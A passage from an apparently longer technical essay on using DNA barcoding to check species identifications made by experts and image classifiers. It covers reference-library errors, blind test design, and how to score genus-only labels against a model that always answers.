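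Mismatches can become more common as a library grows. *Using DNA barcoding to improve invasive pest identification at U.S. ports-of-entry* (Madden, Young and colleagues, 2019) compared specialists' identifications of 201 small moths, mostly larvae, that inspectors had found in imported goods with successive versions of BOLD, including its unpublished records. Between 2009 and 2019, the share of specimens the library could identify rose from 55% to 78.6%. The share whose DNA contradicted the specialists rose from 4.0% to 7.9%, although the specialists' answers had not changed. A specimen the library cannot identify cannot produce a mismatch, so a sparse library makes the specialists look more reliable than they are. Researchers can guard against this by recording the date of each search and keeping the sequences so they can search again later.

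### Better-known organisms

A species accuracy of 13.5% is unusually low. Behrens-Chapuis, Herder and Geiger (2021), in *Adding DNA barcoding to stream monitoring protocols*, checked identifications of insects, snails, worms and other invertebrates from the River Sieg in western Germany and its tributaries. Most of the identifications were the work of a specialist who regularly carries out official water-quality assessments. The team then tried to sequence 859 of the specimens and succeeded with 639:

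| Result | Specimens | Share |
|---|---|---|
| DNA and appearance gave the same name | 479 | 75% |
| DNA gave a different species | 45 | 7% |
| DNA gave a species where the specialist had stopped at a higher rank | 115 | 18% |

Some specimens don't fit these categories cleanly. For five of the 115 specimens in the last row, the DNA name belonged to a different genus from the specialist's, so it contradicted the identification instead of refining it. Two of the 45 "different" specimens were caddisflies that the specialist had narrowed to two species, and the DNA matched one of them. Sorting these cases differently would hardly change the totals, but a study with more partial answers would need a careful rule for scoring them.

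The 7% mismatch rate covers only specimens that could be sequenced. Sequencing worked for all the freshwater shrimps and woodlice relatives, about half of the beetles and only 3.8% of the flatworms, so the rate is almost no evidence about flatworms. The same project checked 715 young fish and found that 99% of the names agreed with DNA. But none of the young salmon or trout gave a barcode, so the check left out two species that people can easily confuse.

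Liu, Ci and colleagues (2017), in *DNA barcoding evaluation and implications for phylogenetic relationships in Lauraceae from China*, tested an expert on the laurel family, a large group of mostly tall trees that includes cinnamon. The expert had misidentified 44 of 409 plants (10.8%), getting the genus wrong for 34 and only the species wrong for the other ten.

This pattern is surprising, since species are harder to distinguish than genera. The likely explanation is that DNA identifies plants less precisely than animals. Of the five DNA regions the team tried, the best distinguished only 57.5% of the species, and the team could read it from only 39% of the plants. The DNA check would have missed any case where the expert confused two species with matching DNA, so the true error rate is probably higher than 10.8%.

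A 2024 comparison from two Swedish universities covers far more animals, over 26,000 insects, and reviews 99 earlier investigations. Linnaeus University's announcement, *DNA-based methods highly effective for identifying insect species*, calls DNA methods "remarkably reliable" but gives neither a mismatch rate nor the number of insects the researchers identified both ways. Part of the work used metabarcoding, which sequences a mixed sample together and produces a list of species. Such a list can show that a survey missed a species, but not which insect someone misidentified. Ko and colleagues' 100 larvae are more informative for measuring the accuracy of identification by eye.

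### Why the error rates differ

Much of the difference comes from the age of the animals. Specialists identify small moths mainly by their adult genitalia, which caterpillars lack. In the Sieg study, 43 of the 45 mismatched invertebrates were immature. Butterflies are much easier to identify. *Questionable Species Names for Distinct Species Clusters* (2025) sorted 149 butterflies from Russia's Middle Volga region into 76 groups by their DNA, and 74 of the groups exactly matched species the researchers had recognized by eye.

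Age alone can't explain why young fish were so easy to identify in the Sieg. *Molecular characterization of juvenile fish from the Amazon estuary* (2023) also checked young fish and found misidentifications in 22% of 46 distinct DNA sequences, compared with about 1% of the Sieg fish. The first figure counts sequences and the second counts individual fish, and a common species that everybody recognizes may contribute hundreds of individuals but only a few sequences. The gap is probably still real, because the German specialist was choosing among about 20 species in a familiar river, while the Amazon coast has many more species.

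Identification by eye also depends on the condition of the specimen. Botanists prefer to identify laurels by their flowers and fruit, but many of the trees had neither when collectors sampled them, so the expert had to rely on leaves and twigs. People who identify fish larvae count fin rays and muscle segments, which they cannot do if the body is damaged.

Error rates also depend on how specific an answer people must give, so a low rate can mean that people are skilled or that they stop before the difficult part. The laboratories in Taiwan were right about four families in five, but only about one species in seven. German monitoring rules allow specialists to stop at the genus for many invertebrates, and they did so, or stopped at a higher level, for 125 of the 639 sequenced specimens. If they had been forced to guess, there would surely have been more than 45 mismatches. The port specialists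 in Madden and colleagues' study named a species for only 77 of the 201 moths, and DNA clearly contradicted just two of those names. In *Coupling and de-coupling of the El Niño Southern Oscillation* (2024), a ten-year survey of fish larvae in Hawaii, the researchers identified a median of 31% to species by eye, compared with 87% of the sequenced larvae by DNA.

Ko and colleagues chose one example of each morphotype, so an obscure larva counted as much as a common one. The Sieg study often included several specimens of the same common species. If laboratories see mostly common larvae in their daily work, they probably do better than they did in Ko's test.

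### What happens after a mismatch

If an identification by eye disagrees with the DNA, at least one of them is usually wrong, but the mismatch does not show which, so someone has to look at the specimen again. Sometimes neither is wrong, because the two names are old and new names for the same species.

Behrens-Chapuis and colleagues did this together with the specialist. They accepted the DNA name in most cases, but one mismatch came from a mislabeled tube. In two others, the DNA name was that of a species not thought to live in the river, and the researchers left these open for further study.

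Liu and colleagues counted an error only if the plant's physical features agreed with the DNA. When a sequence grouped with a species other than the one the expert had named, they compared the pressed specimen with published descriptions and with other specimens in the herbarium. Four trees that the expert had called *Machilus viridis* were in fact *Cinnamomum chago*. This is systematic label noise, and the expert might well have repeated the mistake if asked to identify the trees again without the DNA.

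Sometimes the DNA result is wrong. In one study, BOLD correctly identified six of 17 museum insects, and GenBank, a general DNA database, identified nine. *BOLD and GenBank revisited* (Pentinsaari, Ratnasingham and colleagues, 2020) traced the cause of each error. For seven insects, the earlier researchers had entered the sequence of the opposite DNA strand, which BOLD could not match properly. Correcting this raised BOLD's score to nine, the same as GenBank's.

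Four of the other sequences came from the wrong animal. The supposed mayfly sequence came from a tsetse fly in the same study. The house fly sequence came from a springtail, a tiny animal that had probably become tangled in the fly's legs. The louse sequence came from a parasitic insect of an unrelated order. This seemed very unlikely until Pentinsaari and colleagues checked the museum's loan records and found that the study's researchers had borrowed two such parasites along with the louse.

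In the remaining four cases, the museum's labels were open to doubt. The label on one cricket named a species whose range does not include Virginia, where the cricket came from, so the DNA name was probably right. Paul Hebert, who had proposed DNA barcoding, was one of the investigators and had an interest in defending the libraries, but anyone can check the evidence from loan records and collection sites.

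The libraries contain errors, many of them because people misidentified the original specimens. In the Volga butterfly study, DNA separated nearly all the species correctly, but BOLD gave a single name that matched the identification by eye for only 35 of the 76 groups. A researcher who assumed BOLD's names were correct would have blamed many of these failures on the people who identified the butterflies.

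#### Keeping the specimen

Taxonomists can re-examine a specimen only if it still exists. One of the museum insects was a flea whose DNA placed it in a different genus from the one on its label. Sequencing had used up the whole animal, so Pentinsaari and colleagues could only examine the vial it came from and conclude that someone had probably put the wrong flea in it.

Small specimens make this problem hard to avoid. Pozzobon and colleagues dissolved entire larvae, most of them shorter than 5 mm, to get enough DNA. They photographed each larva first, which preserved some of the evidence, but taxonomists can't examine the specimen from other angles or dissect it afterward. Chan, Chang and colleagues (2024), in *Eyeing DNA barcoding for species identification of fish larvae*, found a better solution for 3,022 larvae from Singapore. They normally took only the right eye, which is less than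 a millimeter across. This kept the left side intact, which is the side scientists conventionally photograph.

Experts don't always agree, even with the specimen at hand. *Toward scalable species descriptions for dark taxa* (2026) describes a comparison in which specialists held conference calls about their differing identifications of bottom-dwelling invertebrates but still could not agree on 14% of them. In such cases it is better to record the specimen as unresolved than to assume that the DNA is right.

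### Blind answers in a fixed order

Ko and colleagues asked for names first and then sequenced the larvae. Chan and colleagues reversed this order. They sequenced every larva, sorted the sequences into 341 groups and had taxonomists examine specimens only where necessary. This saves a lot of work in a survey, but it cannot measure how accurately people identify larvae by eye, because someone who already knows the DNA name will tend to look for features that fit it.

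However, knowing the DNA name helps taxonomists learn which features distinguish species. Pozzobon and colleagues sorted their photographs by DNA name and noticed that three similar species of *Labrisomus*, a small reef fish, differ in the spots on their undersides. One species had two to six spots, and another had seven to 11. The rule is based on only 21 larvae, and it cannot be tested on them because the researchers chose it to fit them. A fair test would need new larvae, identified by their spots before anyone sequences them.

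Whoever designs a blind test must also decide what other information participants may use. The port specialists considered where a shipment came from and which plant the caterpillar was on. That is sensible in their daily work, but it means their results reflect this information as well as their skill at recognizing caterpillars. A classifier added as a sixth laboratory would need the same information as the other five for a fair comparison.

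Re-examination is usually not blind. In the Sieg and laurel studies, the people who re-examined the specimens knew that the DNA result conflicted with the original name, which may have made them too ready to reject it. A stricter procedure would give the specimen and both names to a taxonomist who had not seen it before, without revealing which name came from DNA. It would also include some specimens for which the visual and DNA identifications agreed, since both can give the same wrong name and those errors would otherwise go unchecked.

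## Choosing a channel and testing its independence

DNA has exposed many mistaken identifications, but some of the DNA results were wrong too. Anyone who plans to judge a classifier by a second channel should find out beforehand how that channel fails. Five conditions matter, and each has its own test:

1. The channel measures the property that the label is meant to name. Test: apply it to items whose class is already certain.
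2. Its errors have different causes from those of the labelers and the classifier. Test: trace where its answers come from, and check whether it tends to fail on the same items.
3. The people who read it do not know what the labelers and the classifier answered. Test: submit some items twice under different names and see whether the reading changes.
4. The classifier cannot influence it. Test: follow the classifier's outputs and see whether any of them reach the channel.
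5. It works on ordinary items, not only on easy or valuable ones. Test: try it on a random sample and record how often it gives a result for each kind of item.

DNA barcoding meets none of these conditions perfectly. Its most serious weakness is that the names in its reference libraries come from people who looked at specimens.

### Barcodes and species boundaries

A barcode is a short piece of one gene, so it identifies a species only if that gene differs between species, as it usually does. Huemer, Mutanen and colleagues (2014) studied 1,004 species of moths and butterflies that live in both Finland and Austria, and found that 98.8% had distinctive barcodes (*Testing DNA Barcode Performance in 1000 Species of European Lepidoptera*). Other surveys found more exceptions. According to *DNA barcode reference library for Iberian butterflies*, 7.4% of 299 European butterfly species share barcodes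 with another species, and the sequences of a further 8.0% do not form a single group of their own. *A DNA barcode reference library for Swiss butterflies and forester moths* reports similar problems for 10.1% of species.

Some apparent failures are human errors. Pentinsaari and colleagues cite a study of 4,977 European moths and butterflies in which 60% of the apparent failures came from misidentified specimens, database mistakes or faulty classification. The Swiss researchers had rechecked their doubtful specimens, so their 10.1% probably reflects real biology.

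The biological causes of identical barcodes are recent separation and hybridization. If two species separated recently, their mitochondrial DNA may not have had time to diverge. If they hybridize, one can acquire the other's mitochondria, because animals normally inherit mitochondria only from their mothers. A hybrid female's descendants may mate with her father's species for generations until they look just like it but still carry her mother's mitochondria. Researchers think this is why two European swallowtail butterflies, *Iphiclides podalirius* and *I. feisthamelii*, can have identical barcodes.

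Barcodes can also differ widely within one species. *Questionable Species Names for Distinct Species Clusters* describes two *Hyponephele lycaon* butterflies, caught at the same place on the same day, whose barcodes differed by 7.2%. The barcodes alone suggested two species, but the butterflies' bodies and nuclear genes (those in the cell nucleus, which come from both parents) indicated one.

No single threshold separates these cases. *Comparative performances of DNA barcoding across insect orders* (Virgilio, Backeljau and colleagues, 2010) compared 15,948 barcodes from 1,995 insect species. Differences within a species ranged up to about 7.6%, and average differences between species of the same genus started at about 2.5%, leaving out the most extreme 5% of each. Two barcodes that differ by 5% could therefore come from one species or two.

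When taxonomists disagree about where one species ends and the next begins, nobody can say whether the barcode is right. The European earwig still has one scientific name, although its North American populations belong to three genetic lineages that live in different areas. That name is a correct label under the current classification but might become too coarse if the classification changes.

A published success rate for barcoding means little without its definition of success, because researchers can define success in different ways even when the classification is fixed. In *Figures of merit and statistics for detecting faulty species identification*, Martín, Daniëls and colleagues (2020) applied four definitions to the same 416 sequences, mostly from coral fungi. The strictest counted a species as a success only if all its sequences were more similar to each other than to any other species'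 sequences, and gave a success rate of 32%. The most lenient gave partial credit when several names tied for the closest match, and gave a rate of 73%.

### Missing species and contamination

Library searches usually work well for species in the library. In Virgilio and colleagues' simulations, the closest match had the right name about 95% of the time. But BOLD's validated library then lacked about 98% of known insect species, and a search that always returns the closest match will misname every specimen of a missing species.

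Coverage has improved unevenly. A lack of similar records caused only one of the problem cases among the butterflies of the Middle Volga. *A DNA barcoding framework for taxonomic verification* (Twyford, Beasley and colleagues, 2024) describes checks for the Darwin Tree of Life, a project to sequence the genomes of all species of animals, plants, fungi and protists in Britain and Ireland. It cites a survey of about 76,000 UK species, which found at least one barcode in BOLD for 42.5% of them, but for only 4% under strict quality standards.

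A similarity threshold turns many of the false names into "no match". Virgilio and colleagues also suggest using barcodes to rule names out. If a library has good barcodes for a list of insect pests, a customs laboratory can show that a caterpillar is none of them, even when it cannot identify the caterpillar. Researchers could refute some of a classifier's answers in the same way.

Contamination is rarer. Twyford and colleagues found it in about 1.3% of more than 10,000 animal samples. *Instances of erroneous DNA barcoding of metazoan invertebrates* puts the share of GenBank sequences that came from the wrong organism at less than 1% to 6.96%, depending on the animal group. Contamination is easy to notice when the foreign DNA comes from a distant relative, but if someone swaps two tubes containing similar species, the result looks like an ordinary misidentification.

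### Whether DNA and experts fail on the same species

Poor photographs and contaminated samples are unrelated problems. But species that separated recently tend to look alike and have similar barcodes, so visual identification and DNA barcoding may both be less reliable for the same species.

Suwannasai, Martín and colleagues (2013), in *Fungi in Thailand*, tested for such a link. They judged that experts would probably disagree about 13 of 35 species in two related fungal genera, then checked whether the fungal barcode (a different stretch of DNA from COI) also failed on those species. It failed for ten of the 13 (77%) and 12 of the other 22 (55%). This difference is not statistically significant, but it is in the direction that common ancestry would predict, and 35 species are too few to rule out a substantial link.

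Such a link does not by itself violate conditional independence, which concerns specimens of the same species, but it matters when researchers pool species. Suppose half the specimens belong to easy species, for which human and DNA identifications are each wrong 1% of the time, and half to difficult species, for which each is wrong 30% of the time. Even if the errors are independent within every species, both identifications will be wrong for about 4.5% of all specimens, nearly twice the 2.4% obtained by multiplying the overall error rates. Hybrids are a worse problem, because the same animal may have both a misleading appearance and misleading mitochondria.

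### How morphologists' errors re-enter through the library

Researchers can use DNA to group specimens without looking at them, but the names of the groups still depend on morphologists.

If the DNA reference library contains the same error that the labelers make, it can reverse the result of a comparison. Suppose 100 wasps belong to species B. Labelers mistake 80 of them for the similar species A, while a classifier identifies 90 as B and the other 10 as A. The labelers' true accuracy is 20% and the classifier's is 90%. But if the people who built the library also mistook B for A, the closest match for all 100 wasps will be labeled A. The DNA check will then score the labelers at 80% and the classifier at 10%.

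If only some of the library's records have the wrong name, a search returns conflicting names, which at least warns the user. Such conflicts are common. In *The seven deadly sins of DNA barcoding*, Collins and Cruickshank looked at groups of similar ornamental fish sequences in BOLD that included contributions from several projects. In February 2012, 19 of 54 groups (35%) contained more than one species name. Four months later, 37 of 70 did (53%). They also checked 46 recent papers in one journal that presented barcode data. Only 16 cited any literature to support their identifications, and only three described the physical features used to identify each species.

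The Volga butterfly study shows how such conflicts arise. Of the problems it reports, 30% came from library records with the wrong species name and 26% from records with the name of another genus or family, probably because of contamination or clerical mistakes. Shared barcodes accounted for 22% and unsettled classification for 18%. In more than a dozen of the 41 problem cases, BOLD still proposed the right species with 91–96% confidence because correct records outnumbered wrong ones. Wrong records can also outnumber correct ones, though, and *A review of the earthworm Amynthas masatakae* found that 36 of the 53 sequences of this species had the wrong name.

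Leray, Knowlton and colleagues (2019), in *GenBank is a reliable resource for 21st century biodiversity research*, reached a more favorable conclusion. They grouped about 4.7 million animal sequences by similarity and looked for conflicting names within each group. They estimated that between 0.73% and 3.47% of sequences had the wrong genus or a mistake at a higher rank. They did not test species names, which are the hardest to get right by eye. Their method finds errors only where names conflict, so it misses a mistake made by everyone who contributed to a group.

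Databases can also spread a mistake. If a laboratory names a new specimen from its closest match in a database and then uploads the sequence, the database gains a second record that seems to confirm the first. Leray and colleagues therefore advise against naming sequences from a database search alone. *Correction of GenBank's taxonomic entry error raises a new issue* discusses a fish sequence stored under the name of a related species and warns that such errors mislead later publications.

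Correcting a library can make the test circular in another way. Vihavainen, Kiljunen and colleagues (2025), in *Megabarcoding dark taxa*, compared BOLD's names for 843 Finnish scuttle flies with identifications based mainly on morphology. Only 68% matched, and most of the mismatches came from wrong names in BOLD's records. After the team corrected the records to fit its own identifications, agreement rose to 100%. This is good evidence that barcodes can separate these species, but it doesn't show whether the team's names were right, because the team had now supplied the names on both sides of the comparison.

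Checking labels against a DNA barcode library is less circular when different people identified the library's specimens. British collectors identified one parasitoid wasp as *Lissonota lineata*, but its barcode matched Swedish records of *L. confusa*, a species overlooked in much of Europe. Twyford and colleagues now think *L. lineata* may not live in Britain. A library built only from British identifications might have preserved the mistake.

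### The dispute over BOLD and GenBank

It can be hard to tell whether a mismatch comes from the library, the laboratory or the label. In *Assessment of BOLD and GenBank*, Meiklejohn, Damaso and Robertson (2019) of the FBI Laboratory ran the test of 17 museum insects that Pentinsaari and colleagues later re-examined. They took the museum's names as correct. BOLD's success rate was 35% and GenBank's was 53%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Meiklejohn and colleagues had expected better results and suggested that one explanation was misidentified specimens in the databases.

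Pentinsaari and colleagues instead blamed laboratory errors, search errors and doubtful museum labels. At least one of these problems affected 11 of the 17 insects. After they corrected the searches and excluded the four contaminated samples, both databases gave the museum's name for nine of the remaining 13. They doubted the labels on the other four, citing earlier studies of collections that found wrong species names on 12% of specimens in a genus of robber flies and on 1–25% of certain beetles.

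Their explanation of the laboratory errors is convincing. But excluding the doubtful labels as well removes every failure, so the remaining nine successes out of nine are not evidence of perfect accuracy. Pentinsaari and colleagues acknowledge that the test could not evaluate barcoding for the eight excluded species. A simple 97% similarity threshold would also have rejected most of BOLD's closest matches for the misidentified insects, which were only 60% similar on average.

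*Taxonomic identification accuracy from BOLD and GenBank databases* later compared the two databases using over a thousand insect barcodes from Colombia. BOLD's identifications matched the taxonomists' significantly more often than GenBank's did. Agreement between the two databases adds little confirmation, however. About 75% of GenBank's COI barcodes came from BOLD, and 11% of BOLD's came from GenBank, so both searches may return the same misidentified specimen.

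### The skink test

A library can also have consistent names that are all out of date. Chapple and Ritchie (2013), in *A Retrospective Approach to Testing the DNA Barcoding Method*, tested what would happen in that case, using skinks, a family of lizards. In 1977, a revision based mainly on appearance recognized 23 species in New Zealand. Taxonomists now recognize 55, after decades of work with several kinds of evidence. Chapple and Ritchie gave barcodes from these skinks their 1977 names, then their current names, and measured how well standard methods performed each time:

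| Condition for success | 1977 names | Current names |
|---|---|---|
| The most similar sequence has the same name | 86–98% | 88–99% |
| All sequences with that name are more similar than any others | 26–30% | 63–70% |

(The ranges cover different similarity thresholds.)

The method in the first row did almost as well with a classification that had missed more than half of the species. If two species share the name A, each skink's closest relative is usually from its own species and so is also called A, which the method counts as a success. The method therefore measures whether the library's names are consistent, not whether they are right. The stricter method showed that something was wrong with the 1977 names, but it also failed often with the current ones, because some skinks separated recently and two species hybridize.

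A third method arranged the sequences in a tree and flagged 98 specimens that did not fit the 1977 names. Taxonomists have since assigned 95 of those specimens to different species. However, mitochondrial DNA was part of the evidence for the new classification, so this confirmation is not fully independent.

### Blind reading and influence from the classifier

The people who interpret a sequence can still favor a colleague's answer, so they should set their rules in advance, as Ko and colleagues did for the fish larvae. Chapple and Ritchie note that researchers sometimes blame a mismatch on a faulty library or an undiscovered species without checking either, and that critics therefore describe barcoding as a method that "cannot fail". The Darwin Tree of Life sorts every result into one of four categories, from a definitive match to no match, each with a default consequence. For example, an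 inconsistent match always leads to further checks.

A classifier could affect the reference library used to identify an insect from its DNA, even though it cannot change the DNA itself. *Exploring Machine Learning for the Curation of DNA Barcode Reference Libraries* describes using machine learning to clean up a library of marine fish barcodes. If curators used a photo classifier to clean up a library, that library could no longer serve as an independent check on the classifier. Researchers can guard against this by keeping a copy of the library from before the classifier existed.

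Influence in the other direction, from barcodes to labels, is already a problem. The BIOSCAN-5M team edited some of the dataset's names in light of the barcodes, so a classifier trained on those names may have learned the barcode library's mistakes. If researchers then test it against the same library, these shared errors will count as correct answers. To avoid this, they would need test specimens whose names come from another source.

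### Ordinary specimens

Barcoding is cheap enough for routine use. The Darwin Tree of Life project pays £2.23 or £6.60 per sample, depending on the sequencing method. Vihavainen and colleagues obtained good barcodes from 8,363 of 9,120 randomly chosen scuttle flies (92%).

Other animals are harder to barcode. In the Darwin Tree of Life project, barcoding failed for about 2% of land and freshwater animals but about half of marine ones. The project no longer requires barcodes for some groups that are easy to recognize and hard to sequence, such as large, slimy sea molluscs. That makes sense for a genome project, but leaving easily recognized animals out of an accuracy test would understate human accuracy. Old museum specimens are also hard to barcode. Meiklejohn and colleagues obtained the full barcode from only 12 of their 17 insects and had to use shorter fragments for the rest.

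### Remedies

Nuclear DNA helps identify hybrids and animals or plants that carry mitochondria from another species. In *Evaluating DNA Barcoding for Species Identification and Discovery in European Gracillariid Moths*, DNA sampled from across the nuclear genome disagreed strongly with mitochondrial DNA in four of the five species studied. Five species are too few to estimate a general rate, but the result shows that the problem matters in practice. The Darwin Tree of Life's botanists had identified two geraniums as different species, but mixed signals in a nuclear barcode suggested that both were hybrids. A specialist confirmed that they belonged to the same named hybrid.

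Type specimens help with wrong names. A type is the specimen to which a biologist attached the species name when first describing the species, so sequencing it links the name to DNA without anyone having to identify the species again. Pentinsaari and colleagues would ideally take each species' main reference sequence from its type, but they note that about 90% of multicellular species have not been formally described and so have no type. Many types are also old, which makes their DNA hard to read.

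Another approach is to leave out names at first. For discovering species with barcodes, Collins and Cruickshank recommend grouping the sequences by similarity alone and comparing the groups with the names afterward. The same procedure would show whether a classifier gives one name to two genetic groups or splits a single group at random, but not whether it consistently swaps the names of two species, because its groups would still match the DNA. The genetic groups also correspond only approximately to species. Among the 51 Finnish scuttle fly species, five were each split between two groups, and two others shared one.

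Geography can settle some of the remaining cases. In five of the 13 cases of shared or nearly shared barcodes in the Volga study, the other species lived nowhere near the region. But range maps depend on human identifications, and species move. The barcode of a Scottish wasp matched both a common species and *Plectiscus callidulus*, which nobody had recorded in Britain. A rule based on geography would have chosen the common species, but a taxonomist compared the wasp with museum specimens and found that it was *P. callidulus*.

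If a species is defined as a group whose members breed with each other, breeding is the most direct evidence. Researchers can cross living animals or study their courtship. Several North American cricket species, for example, can be reliably distinguished only by their songs or life histories. Both methods require living animals and take far more time than sequencing DNA from a leg, so they are better suited to settling the boundary between two species than to checking thousands of labels.

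### DNA as the arbiter

The main reasons to use DNA as the deciding evidence are consistency and scale. Two laboratories that sequence the same insect should get the same result, and anyone can repeat the search, whereas identification by eye depends on who is looking. DNA also works on animals that experts cannot identify. Vihavainen and colleagues had no identification key for females of the fly genus *Phora*, but could match the females' barcodes to those of males. There are also too few taxonomists to do the work by eye. According to the same paper, a Swedish insect inventory identified only 1% of its samples to species in two decades.

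DNA can also correct experts who are confidently wrong. Two moths from Kent looked exactly like *Agrotis catalaunensis*, a southern European species, and some experts identified them as that species from photographs. Their DNA barcodes indicated *A. puta*, a very common British moth whose wing pattern evidently can be misleading. A classifier trained on these experts' labels might well make the same mistake.

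The reason to combine DNA with morphology is that many disagreements between them are not the expert's fault. In the Darwin Tree of Life, about 20% of animal samples needed further checks after barcoding, some because the library had no match or several, but experts changed only 3.5% of the names. DNA raised doubts about 58 of 869 seed plants, and botanists renamed 14 of the 58 and left 20 unresolved. Automatically accepting the DNA name would probably have introduced many errors. *Utility of GenBank and the Barcode of Life Data Systems (BOLD)*, a paper on flies used as forensic evidence, says that ambiguous barcode identifications remain questionable without support from other DNA, morphology or ecology. Chapple and Ritchie also favor combined evidence, even though their barcode study took a few months and the modern revision of the skinks took over two decades.

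Combining DNA and morphological evidence is clearly better for cataloging species, but when a classifier is being measured against its labelers, a morphologist who settles disagreements using the same features as the labelers may reintroduce their errors. DNA alone should therefore determine the identification for species whose barcodes are known to be distinct in the region and whose names in the reference library rest on carefully checked specimens. A small remaining error rate is acceptable if researchers can estimate it and correct for it. For other species, researchers should choose the additional evidence before seeing any results, and prefer features that the photographs do not show, such as nuclear genes or the shape of the genitalia.

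## Scoring coarse and partial human labels

A DNA barcode often identifies a specimen's species, but the person who labeled the specimen may have named only the genus. Anyone comparing an expert with a classifier has to decide how much credit to give such a coarse label, and that decision can change which of them scores higher.

### Why experts stop at genus

Often the photograph doesn't contain enough information to identify the species. *RealBirdID* (Lawrence, Chasmai and colleagues, 2026) collected 3,253 bird photographs from iNaturalist, a website where volunteers identify each other's observations of wild organisms. The volunteers had agreed on nothing more specific than a genus for these birds, and they explained why in their comments. Some species can be told apart only by their songs. In other photographs, something blocked the view, the bird was at a bad angle, or the image quality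 was too poor.

Experts stop at even coarser ranks when they label pictures of whole trap catches. Even with a list of the groups that DNA had identified in each catch, the expert in Orsholm and colleagues' study was confident of the order for only 84.1% of the animals, the family for 25.4%, the genus for 3.3% and the species for 0.4%.

Most classifiers name a species every time. Language models can decline, but how often they decline depends heavily on the wording of the question. Lawrence and colleagues tested several models from 2025 on the birds that volunteers could not name. One model declined for about 3% to 23% of the photographs, depending on which of 15 equivalent wordings they used. Telling another model to refuse if it was unsure raised its average refusal rate from 15% to 67%. When models declined, they almost never gave the missing song as the reason.

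### An expert who abstains and a model that always answers

Suppose DNA has established the species of 100 specimens. An expert names a species for 60 of them, 48 correctly, and gives only the genus for the other 40. A model names a species for all 100 and is correct on 51 of the 60 that the expert identified to species and 19 of the other 40.

| Score | Expert | Model |
|---|---|---|
| Right species, out of all 100 specimens | 48% | 70% |
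| Right species, out of the 60 the expert named | 80% | 85% |
| Right species, out of all the names each one gave | 80% | 70% |

The first and third rows count the answers with and without blanks, as Ko and colleagues did for fish larvae. The first suits a survey that needs a name for every specimen, and the third suits someone deciding whether to trust a given name. The second row helps show whether the model could replace the expert on specimens the expert is willing to name, because it compares the two on the same items. But the expert chose those items, probably because they were easier, and the model was right less than half the time on the other 40.

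The expert is ahead only in the third row, because the model gave 30 wrong names and the expert gave 12. If a wrong name does *c* times as much harm as a right name does good, the model's net benefit is 70 − 30*c* and the expert's is 48 − 12*c*. The model is the better choice only if *c* is below about 1.2.

A fairer test would let the model abstain too. Lawrence and colleagues have the model name a species only when its confidence reaches a threshold, and they measure performance at every possible threshold. In the example, the researchers could keep only the model's 60 most confident names. If 54 of those were right, the model would beat the expert by 90% to 80% while giving the same number of names. This works only if the model's confidence reflects its accuracy. The models in the bird study were barely better than chance at separating answerable photographs from unanswerable ones.

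Researchers can also ask the expert for a best guess. Orsholm and colleagues let their expert attach several names to one animal. If the expert entered both the order Lepidoptera and the family Tortricidae, they treated the order as certain and the family as tentative. If the expert entered two families, they treated both as tentative and the lowest group containing both as certain. Including tentative names raised the share of animals identified to family from 25.4% to 35.5%. Recording names this way lets researchers compare the expert's firm answers with the model's confident ones, and the expert's guesses with the model's guesses. However, this expert chose names mainly from DNA results, so checking them against the same DNA would overstate how well an expert can identify animals from the photographs alone.

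### Credit by rank

Another approach gives partial credit for the ranks that an answer gets right. Snæbjarnarson, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Taxonomy-Aware Evaluation of Vision-Language Models*, apply it to models that describe images in their own words and may call a Norway spruce a "conifer". They use two measures:

hierarchical precision = matching ranks ÷ ranks in the answer

hierarchical recall = matching ranks ÷ ranks in the true identification

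Wrong information in an answer lowers its precision, and missing information lowers its recall. If we count four ranks, from order to species, possible answers for the Californian ant would score as follows.

| Answer | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| *Tapinoma sessile* | 100% | 100% |
| *Tapinoma*, no species | 100% | 75% |
| A different species of *Tapinoma* | 75% | 75% |
| An ant, no genus | 100% | 50% |
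| A species from another ant genus | 50% | 50% |

If the expert and the model always get the genus right in the example of 100 specimens, the expert has an average precision of 97% and recall of 87%, while the model scores 92.5% on both. The expert therefore makes fewer false statements, but the model provides more correct information.

Researchers often combine precision and recall into their harmonic mean, F1, but this can reward guessing. For the ant, stopping at the genus gives an F1 of 0.86, a wrong species of *Tapinoma* gives 0.75 and the right species gives 1. Guessing therefore raises the expected F1 whenever the guess has more than a 43% chance of being right. Someone who considers wrong names especially harmful should report precision and recall separately.

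The result also depends on which ranks count. *Hierarchy-Aware Supervised Uncertainty Estimation for Black-box LLM Taxonomic Reasoning* (2026) leaves out kingdom and phylum because all of its items share them. If the score for the ant included kingdom, phylum and class, someone who called it a beetle would get three of seven ranks right while knowing only that it was an insect. *GHiML* (2026), which deals with photographs of seabed life, points out that scores based on steps in a hierarchy usually give every step the same weight, although two species in one genus are typically far more alike than two phyla.

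Even so, giving credit by rank can reveal differences that species accuracy doesn't show. *Hierarchical Deep Learning for Diatom Image Classification* (2025) compares two classifiers of diatoms, a group of microscopic algae. Both identified the correct species in 69.4% of 219 test images. But 92.5% of the first classifier's errors were species in the correct genus, compared with 67.2% of the second's. The simplest way to show such differences is to report accuracy separately at each rank, as researchers have done for people and machines identifying aquatic insects.

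### Coarse labels and harder photographs

Leaving out the items with genus-only labels can inflate a classifier's score, because people stop at the genus on the harder items. In the example, the model would score 85% on the items with species labels, although its true accuracy on all 100 specimens is 70%.

This also causes trouble during training. When a photograph has only a genus label, the usual method rewards the classifier for the total probability it gives to all species in that genus, however it divides that probability among them. Mohammad and Younis (2026), in *Arbor*, show that this method is exact only if the labels are "coarsened at random", which in their setting means that every species in a genus is equally likely to receive a genus-only label. The condition fails badly if people never name some of the species. The classifier is then not trained to withhold a species name for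 photographs of those species, and it assigns them to similar species that do have labels.

Arbor adds an extra class to each affected genus, meaning "some other species of this genus". A genus-only label can then arise in two ways. The animal may belong to a species that people never name, or it may belong to a species that they name only some of the time. If *q* is the share of photographs of nameable species that receive only a genus label, the training penalty for a genus-only photograph is:

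penalty = −log(probability of "some other species" + *q* × total probability of the nameable species)

A *q* below 1 gives the classifier a reason to use the extra class.

Mohammad and Younis first tested Arbor on photographs from iNaturalist whose species they knew. They removed all the species labels for one species in each genus and a random 90% of the other species labels. Arbor gave the right genus without naming a species for 68% of photographs of the hidden species, compared with 46% for the best competing method. But it was less accurate on the remaining species, at 59.4% compared with 64.6% for the best competitor.

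They then used genus-only labels from real iNaturalist users. This dataset covered 55 genera, with 778 species that had labeled training photographs and 2,904 that had none. Arbor recognized only 48–49% of photographs of the unlabeled species. An older method, hierarchical novelty detection, recognized 56% but was less accurate on the labeled species. Another competitor slightly outperformed Arbor on both kinds of species.

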